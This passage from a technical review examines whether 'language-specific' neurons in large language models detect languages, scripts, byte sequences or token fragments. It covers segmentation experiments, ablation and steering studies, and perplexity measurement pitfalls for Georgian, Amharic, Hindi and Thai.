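A new segmentation usually has more tokens than the canonical one, so Ghosh and Jyothi also ran one of the tasks with segmentations within 5% of the canonical length. Most of the performance loss remained, so the models were sensitive to which tokens they received as well as to how many. Performance tended to fall more in languages that the tokenizers already split into small pieces.

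They also tested how segmentation affects the models' internal vectors. They took the final-layer vector at the last token of each sentence and used it to find the sentence's translation in another language. Thai was the most sensitive to segmentation in all three models, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally more robust. Punctuation may explain Thai's sensitivity, so the result doesn't necessarily support a token-based explanation of Thai units. Thai sentences normally don't end in a full stop, so a new segmentation can change the token that supplies the vector. In most other languages that token is a punctuation mark, which stays the same.

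These experiments split text no further than one token per character, so they don't show what happens when a model receives a character as bytes. Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, out of their main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. The next step for these languages would be to split the characters themselves into bytes.

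In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models cope with English text split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the model's vectors with the input vectors for whole tokens and measured the share of the original tokens that appeared among the five closest matches at any position. On four sets of questions, at each model's best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 3.2 3B recovered 56–71%, and Qwen2.5 7B recovered 51–55%.

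The models seem to use these recovered words. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of each vector that matched the original token, accuracy fell, especially if they began in an early layer. When they stopped the characters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words. Recovering words doesn't guarantee good performance. Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost 35.8 percentage points on the easiest set of questions, compared with 2.3 for Qwen.

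If models rebuild Georgian words in the same way, a later unit that depends on the rebuilt word should respond similarly however the tokenizer split the word. Yang and colleagues did not test this. They write that their analysis doesn't cover multilingual or byte-level tokenization, and that they haven't identified the neurons responsible for word recovery. Ghosh and Jyothi compared answers and sentence vectors, not the activity of single units. So neither study shows whether a unit that LAPE selects for Georgian would still respond to Georgian if the text were segmented differently.

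The methods for such an experiment already exist:

1. Select Georgian units from ordinary text and keep that set fixed.
2. Run the same sentences with the canonical tokens, with a different segmentation of equal length, with one token per letter where the vocabulary allows it, and with one token per byte.
3. Compare activity per letter or per word, since the number of tokens changes.
4. Check that the model can still read each version, for example by having it translate the sentences.

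The equal-length version changes which tokens appear but not how many, so it separates the two effects. A neuron that detects the token E1 83 should be less active wherever the new segmentation removes that token, while one that counts tokens should change little on average.

The last step is necessary because a Georgian unit that stops responding when the text is split into bytes may have depended on the old tokens, or the model may no longer recognize the words. A unit that keeps responding is easier to interpret, since it can't depend on tokens that are gone. Llama 3.1 is hard to test this way because it loses so much accuracy on unfamiliar segmentations. Additional training may not help much. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on many segmentations of the same English questions, and its accuracy rose, but the relative loss from random segmentation was 8.6%, compared with 8.5% before.

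### Models converted to bytes

Some researchers change the tokenizer permanently and then retrain the model. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 to receive every byte as a separate token. The original vocabulary of 248,320 entries already contained the 256 single bytes, so they kept those and some special symbols and deleted the rest.

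Before retraining, the original network predicted text poorly when it was given only bytes. It averaged 3.02 bits per byte on Chinese text and 4.43 on English, where 8 would mean that it had learned nothing about which bytes are likely. The original tokenizer keeps 99.4% of Chinese characters whole, so the model had had little training on their bytes. After the first stage of training, it averaged 0.90 bits per byte on Chinese. A model whose tokenizer normally keeps Georgian letters whole might have similar trouble with Georgian bytes, and its language units could stop activating for that reason alone.

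Zhang and colleagues also saw a gap between reading words and using them. After the first stage of training, the model answered none of 12 questions that asked for the Chinese equivalent of an English term, although it did well on similar questions in English. After the second stage, it answered all 12. They think the model kept the knowledge but lost the connection between Chinese word forms and their meanings. If so, a unit for Chinese vocabulary might stop responding after the conversion and recover later.

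The finished model performed about as well as the original on several benchmarks and better on tasks that involve spelling. But comparing individual neurons between the two models would be hard, because the training changed all the language model's weights and a neuron in the same position could now have a different function. It would be better to replace the vocabulary and train only the vectors for the new tokens, so that the neurons are identical under both tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues describe several methods for moving a model to another vocabulary that begin by constructing new token vectors, so part of this procedure already exists.

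Researchers can also train new models on a different encoding of the script. Jang and colleagues describe one called SCRIPT, which represents each character by its Unicode block and its position in that block. Georgian and Amharic letters would no longer share a first symbol. But every ordinary Georgian letter would begin with the symbol for the Georgian block, so a neuron that detects that symbol would be almost impossible to distinguish from one that detects the script.

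One of the encodings that Jang and colleagues designed is more useful here. Like UTF-8, it uses three symbols for each Georgian letter, but it drops the constant prefix, so the first symbol varies from letter to letter. Comparing it with UTF-8 would show whether a unit depends on the repeated bytes E1 83 or only on the length of the sequence. The models that Jang and colleagues trained can't be used for this test, because each learned a single language and a selection score compares several. The test would require two multilingual models that differ only in how they encode Georgian.

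### Predictions for Georgian and Amharic

Four comparisons would distinguish between the explanations. They are easiest to describe for a byte-level tokenizer that usually splits each Georgian or Ethiopic letter into two tokens, one for the first two bytes and one for the third. The byte explanation then has two versions, because a unit could respond to either token.

Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic and, in most tokenizers, has nearly the same number of tokens per word. A unit that is active on Amharic but not on Tigrinya is therefore unlikely to be a byte, fragment or script detector.

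If the tokenizer splits both Georgian and Amharic finely, comparing the two should reveal a neuron that detects fragments. It would also reveal a neuron that detects a particular third byte, because the Georgian letter ა and the Ethiopic character ሐ both end in the byte 90. Tests on Amharic and romanized Georgian cannot show whether a neuron detects the token E1 83 or the Georgian script. Researchers can distinguish these only by splitting each Georgian letter into three single bytes, which removes the token E1 83 but leaves the letters unchanged.

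| Explanation | Amharic unit, tested on Tigrinya | Georgian unit, tested on Amharic | Georgian unit, tested on romanized Georgian | Georgian unit, tested on Georgian forced into bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte detector: first two bytes, such as E1 83 | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Byte detector: third byte, such as 90 | active | active where characters end in the same byte | silent | active on the same bytes |
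| Fragment detector | active | active | active only where words are still in many pieces | active, usually on more tokens |
| Script detector | active | silent | silent | active, if the model still recognizes the letters |
| Language detector | silent, or weakly active on related words | silent | active, if the model can read the spelling | active, if the model can still read the words |

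## What switching units off and on can prove

Switching off language-specific units often hurts one language more than the rest, which should not happen if the units are only a by-product of how researchers score them. Tang and colleagues set the neurons that LAPE had selected in Llama 2 to zero, one language at a time, and predictions worsened mainly in the language whose neurons were off. Switching off random neurons produced no such pattern. The researchers also had GPT-4 rate the 70-billion-parameter version's answers from 1 to 10. With the French neurons off, the average rating fell from 4.19 to 2.50 for French answers and from 3.51 to 2.29 for Spanish ones. Ratings for Indonesian and Chinese answers each fell by about 0.6 points.

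This is the best evidence that such units matter. For French, it also weakens the explanation that the units respond to script, because Indonesian uses the same alphabet but suffered no more than Chinese. Georgian doesn't allow this check, because removing a unit for its letters and removing a unit for the language would both harm Georgian text.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAE features. At one layer, they subtracted the part of each token's vector that lay along a feature's direction, then let the model continue. They tested ten languages, including Thai, and removing a language's two highest-scoring features raised the prediction loss far more in that language than in the other nine. Removing the French features raised the loss most in French, less in Spanish and hardly at all in Japanese. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish,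 which explains part of the increase in Spanish.

In some layers, removing both French features together harmed the model's French more than the two separate removals combined. Each feature can apparently compensate in part for the loss of the other. A unit may therefore have a role even if removing it alone does little, and a researcher who switched off Georgian byte detectors one at a time could miss all of them.

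### Switching units on

Boosting units can also change the language a model answers in. When Tang and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2 questions in Indonesian, it replied in Indonesian only 40% of the time. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level on Indonesian text increased this to 99%, and GPT-4 rated the content slightly higher. The other answers were presumably mostly in English, which uses the same letters and bytes, so boosting a byte or script detector is very unlikely to have caused the change.

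In the 21-language study, Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer questions in a different language from the one used to ask them. They asked six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language. While the model answered, they switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the average activation of the target language's neurons at every token. In the best setting, 55.4% of the answers came out in the target language, compared with 43.3% when they added the activation without switching anything off. The method worked better for well-represented languages, including Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, than for languages the model had probably seen less of. Korean has the second-smallest set of neurons at the cut-off used here, so controlling the answer's language doesn't require a large set.

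An automatic classifier judged which language each answer was in. For German, it had to distinguish German from other languages written in Latin letters. Korean has its own script, so almost any text in that script would count as a success. The Korean result therefore doesn't show whether the units affect the language or only the script.

Steering may also need to affect only the start of an answer. Suppose a boosted unit makes the token E1 83 likely there. Once the model has completed one Georgian letter, its ordinary predictions favour another, and the rest could be fluent Georgian. Boosting that token throughout the answer, however, would tend to produce malformed text, because every E1 83 needs a third byte after it. If a strong, constant boost to the unit still gave well-formed text, the unit would probably be doing something other than promoting E1 83, unless other boosted units promoted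 the third bytes.

Rahmanisa and colleagues boosted Thai neurons in small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs. They gave each model factual sentences in Indonesian with the answer missing, then compared the probabilities of the Indonesian answer and its equivalent in another language. Their score is the share of sentences in which boosting shifted the balance towards the other language:

| Target language | Score, starting from Indonesian | Relation to Indonesian |
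|---|---|---|
| Thai | 100% | different script |
| Tamil | 98% to 100% | different script |
| Dutch | 100% | same alphabet, distant language |
| Malay | 48% to 57% in five of six settings | same alphabet, close relative |

These figures are for neurons set to values typical of the target language. The Dutch result shows that such neurons can distinguish languages that share an alphabet, but for Malay they did about as well as chance. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that the models have difficulty telling Malay from Indonesian. Thai is an easier target because its script, tokens and vocabulary all differ from those of Indonesian. We can't tell from the score which difference accounts for the result. The score also counts any shift, however small, so 100% does not mean that the models answered in Thai.

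Deng and colleagues also steered output language, with success rates for Thai between 78% and 91%. But they used their features only to determine when to add a separate steering vector, computed from the average difference between two languages, so these rates are weak evidence of what the Thai features do on their own.

A model can also answer in Thai when no neurons are boosted. Gurgurov and colleagues put 70 English questions to Llama 3.1 while switching off the neurons for more and more languages. With the English neurons off, it sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. After they also switched off the neurons for German, Russian, Arabic and the main Romance languages, some answers came in Thai, Vietnamese or Chinese. Thai and Vietnamese were not in the panel, so the researchers had never selected neurons for them. The model seems to rank whole languages against one another,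 but most steps in this sequence also changed the script.

### Whether the effects carry over to other tasks

A unit that held knowledge of a language might help with more than choosing the output. The evidence is mixed. According to Gurgurov and colleagues' summary, Mondal and colleagues' *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that replacing neuron activations or fine-tuning the neurons brought little improvement on tests of reasoning about pairs of sentences and answering questions about a passage. Rahmanisa and colleagues found that boosting another language's neurons lowered average accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning by 3.4 to 7.2 points, depending on the model, while boosting a language's own neurons changed it by less than 1.5 points.

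Gurgurov and colleagues report modest gains for many pairs of languages, especially related ones. They say their results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues because they used a wider range of languages, did not fine-tune, and added to a neuron's activation instead of replacing it. But boosting the neurons of almost any language improved performance in Hindi and Urdu, which is hard to explain by anything specific to those two languages.

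Poor transfer would be equally consistent with units that handle only bytes or letters and with a unit that selects Georgian as the output language but contributes nothing to reasoning. These tests therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Hindi with its units changed

Verma and colleagues came closest to testing the explanations by intervention, because they grouped neurons by how they had responded to altered text. They set one group, the neurons that LAPE selected for Hindi in its native script but not for romanized Hindi, to their average activation on English across all layers at once. They set another group, the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled text, to zero. They measured the effect on 100 sentences per language as a perplexity ratio, where 1 means no change and higher values mean worse predictions.

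| Neurons changed | Text | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script only | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Native script only | English | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Native and romanized | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Normal and shuffled | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Normal and shuffled | English | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.05 |

In the Llama models, changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons altered perplexity by less than 6%. The random control for the 2.79 in the table was 1.06.

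The 0.31 seems to mean that the smallest model predicted Hindi far better once its Hindi neurons behaved as if it were reading English. Verma and colleagues examined what the model wrote and found that it often abandoned Hindi for fluent English, which is easier for it to predict. That would explain a low perplexity on the model's own output, but not on fixed Hindi sentences, to which a model shifted towards English should assign lower probability. The same change made Llama 3 8B almost eight times worse, which Verma and colleagues attribute to switches into other languages such as Bengali.

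The perplexities also look odd. The published changes imply that Llama 3.2 1B started with a perplexity of roughly 2,350 on English, which is equivalent to choosing among 2,350 equally likely tokens at each step of ordinary prose. In Gemma, switching off random neurons gave perplexity ratios ranging from 0.15 to 3.15. The Gemma figures are weak support for any conclusion because these controls are so unstable and because switching off the shuffle-stable neurons had no significant effect on Hindi (p = 0.173).

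In the Llama models, changing the neurons selected for both native and romanized Hindi, the most likely language detectors, had little effect. There were probably far fewer of these than of neurons selected only for native script, which could explain the small effect, so the result doesn't show that script matters more than language. At the average overlap of 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B, sets of equal size would contain about four native-only neurons for each one selected for both.

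Another weakness of the random controls is that they match the selected neurons in number but not in activity. LAPE's threshold favours highly active neurons, and switching those off may do more harm regardless of what they detect. A fairer control would use neurons that are just as active on Hindi but also active on other languages.

### Why damage does not identify the cause

Suppose Georgian reaches a model as bytes, and one late neuron raises the probability of byte 83 after byte E1. With that neuron switched off, the model predicts Georgian worse but predicts English and Spanish as well as before. This looks the same as the damage Tang and colleagues found for French, although the neuron contains no Georgian vocabulary or grammar. A script detector or a language detector could produce the same pattern.

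The comparisons with romanized Georgian and with Tigrinya are also useful in experiments that switch units off. If the model can read Georgian in both spellings, removing a language detector should make it worse at both, while removing a byte detector should leave its performance on romanized Georgian unchanged. If switching off a group of units makes the model worse at Amharic but not at Tigrinya, the bytes and script that the two languages share can't be the reason.

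### Measuring the damage

Most of these studies measure harm by perplexity or loss per token, both of which depend on how finely the tokenizer splits the text. A model's loss on a token, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token.

In the example below, the model's total loss on a character is 3 bits, and switching off a unit adds another 3 bits. The second column is for a tokenizer that keeps the character whole, and the third is for one that splits it into three bytes, with the loss spread evenly across them.

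| | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token before | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Perplexity before | 2³ = 8 | 2¹ = 2 |
| Loss per token after | 6 bits | 2 bits |
| Perplexity after | 2⁶ = 64 | 2² = 4 |
| Perplexity ratio | 8 | 2 |

The damage to the character is the same, but the perplexity ratio is four times as large when the character is one token. Plotting the increase in perplexity instead, as Tang and colleagues did, exaggerates the gap further, to 56 against 2. In general, if removing a unit adds *d* bits per character and the tokenizer uses *k* tokens per character, the perplexity ratio is 2 to the power of *d*/*k*.

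Languages that the tokenizer splits finely can therefore look more robust than they are. If switching off some units raises the loss by 12 bits per word, per-token perplexity only doubles in a language with 12 tokens per word, which is about the rate for Amharic in Llama 3.1. In English, at 1.2 tokens per word, the same increase would multiply perplexity by 1,024.

Verma and colleagues' figures are open to doubt, but they can illustrate the size of the correction. The ratio of 2.79 for Hindi means about 1.5 extra bits per token, roughly nine times the 0.16 extra bits implied by the ratio of 1.12 for English. If Hindi takes as many tokens per word in Llama 3 as Nepali does (3.76), the increase is about 5.6 bits per Hindi word and 0.2 per English word, an almost thirtyfold difference.

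Loss per character avoids the problem, because the number of characters doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Loss per byte works just as well for comparing two tokenizers on the same text. But it makes Georgian seem less affected than English in comparisons between languages, because a Georgian letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. For translated sentences, total loss per sentence is the simplest fair comparison.

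Average loss hides which tokens became harder to predict. In Georgian text split into single bytes, extra loss concentrated on the predictable second byte, 83, would suggest that the switched-off units tracked bytes or the script. Extra loss on the third byte, which identifies the letter, would suggest that the model had lost some of its knowledge of Georgian words or spelling.

### What the broken text looks like

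The mistakes a model makes after an intervention can be more revealing than the amount of damage. For Georgian or Amharic units, the types to look for are these:

| Failure | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid UTF-8 | E1 83 followed by a space | units that help complete characters |
| Letters of another script inside a word | საქართველო written as საქartvelo | units that select the script |
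| Fluent text in another language of the same script | Tigrinya in place of Amharic | units that select the language |
| Fluent text in a language with another script | English in place of Georgian | either script or language selection |

Some errors fall between these types. If the Georgian letter ა (E1 83 90) came out as the Ethiopic ሐ (E1 88 90), the output would be a valid character, but only the second byte would have changed. The unit that was switched off might have predicted that byte or kept the model in the Georgian script.

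The clearest published failures involve script. With the shuffle-stable neurons off, Llama 3.2 1B wrote the Hindi word किरायेदारों ("tenants") as किरायedarों. The Latin letters "edar" spell the sounds they replace, and the rest of the word, including its Hindi ending, is intact. When Tang and colleagues switched off Llama 2's neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model wrote much of its answer in Traditional characters. It also replaced two characters in the Chinese name of Mount Everest with "my" and "ma", and "ma" is the correct romanization of the character it replaced.

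After the researchers switched off groups of neurons in Gemma, one of its Chinese sentences contained the Thai word for "season" in place of the Chinese word. The meaning stayed the same, but the language and script both changed. Other outputs changed from Hindi to English in the middle of a word, so these groups of neurons probably influence the choice of both language and script.

In another example, the model began the Hindi word वर्षीय ("years old") with the Bengali letter ব, which is hard to explain as an error in one byte. The Hindi letter व is E0 A4 B5 and the Bengali one is E0 A6 AC, so two bytes differ. Changing only A4 to A6 would have produced an unassigned Unicode code point. ব is also the letter that Bengali uses in its version of the word.

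However, byte failures are unlikely to appear in Hindi. Llama 3's tokenizer uses fewer than four tokens per Hindi word, so it must keep most Devanagari characters whole, and the model can't easily leave a character unfinished when one token contains all of it. Amharic in the same model would be a much better test, because nearly all its tokens are partial characters.

Such a test would need a baseline, because the small translation models that Moon and colleagues trained with Llama 2's tokenizer sometimes wrote invalid bytes with no units switched off. Researchers should also save the tokens themselves, because software that turns them into text may replace or drop invalid bytes. A more sensitive measure would be the total probability the model gives, at each step inside a character, to tokens that would make the sequence invalid. If switching off "Amharic" units raised that total, it would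 show damage to byte completion even when the model's top choice was still a valid byte.
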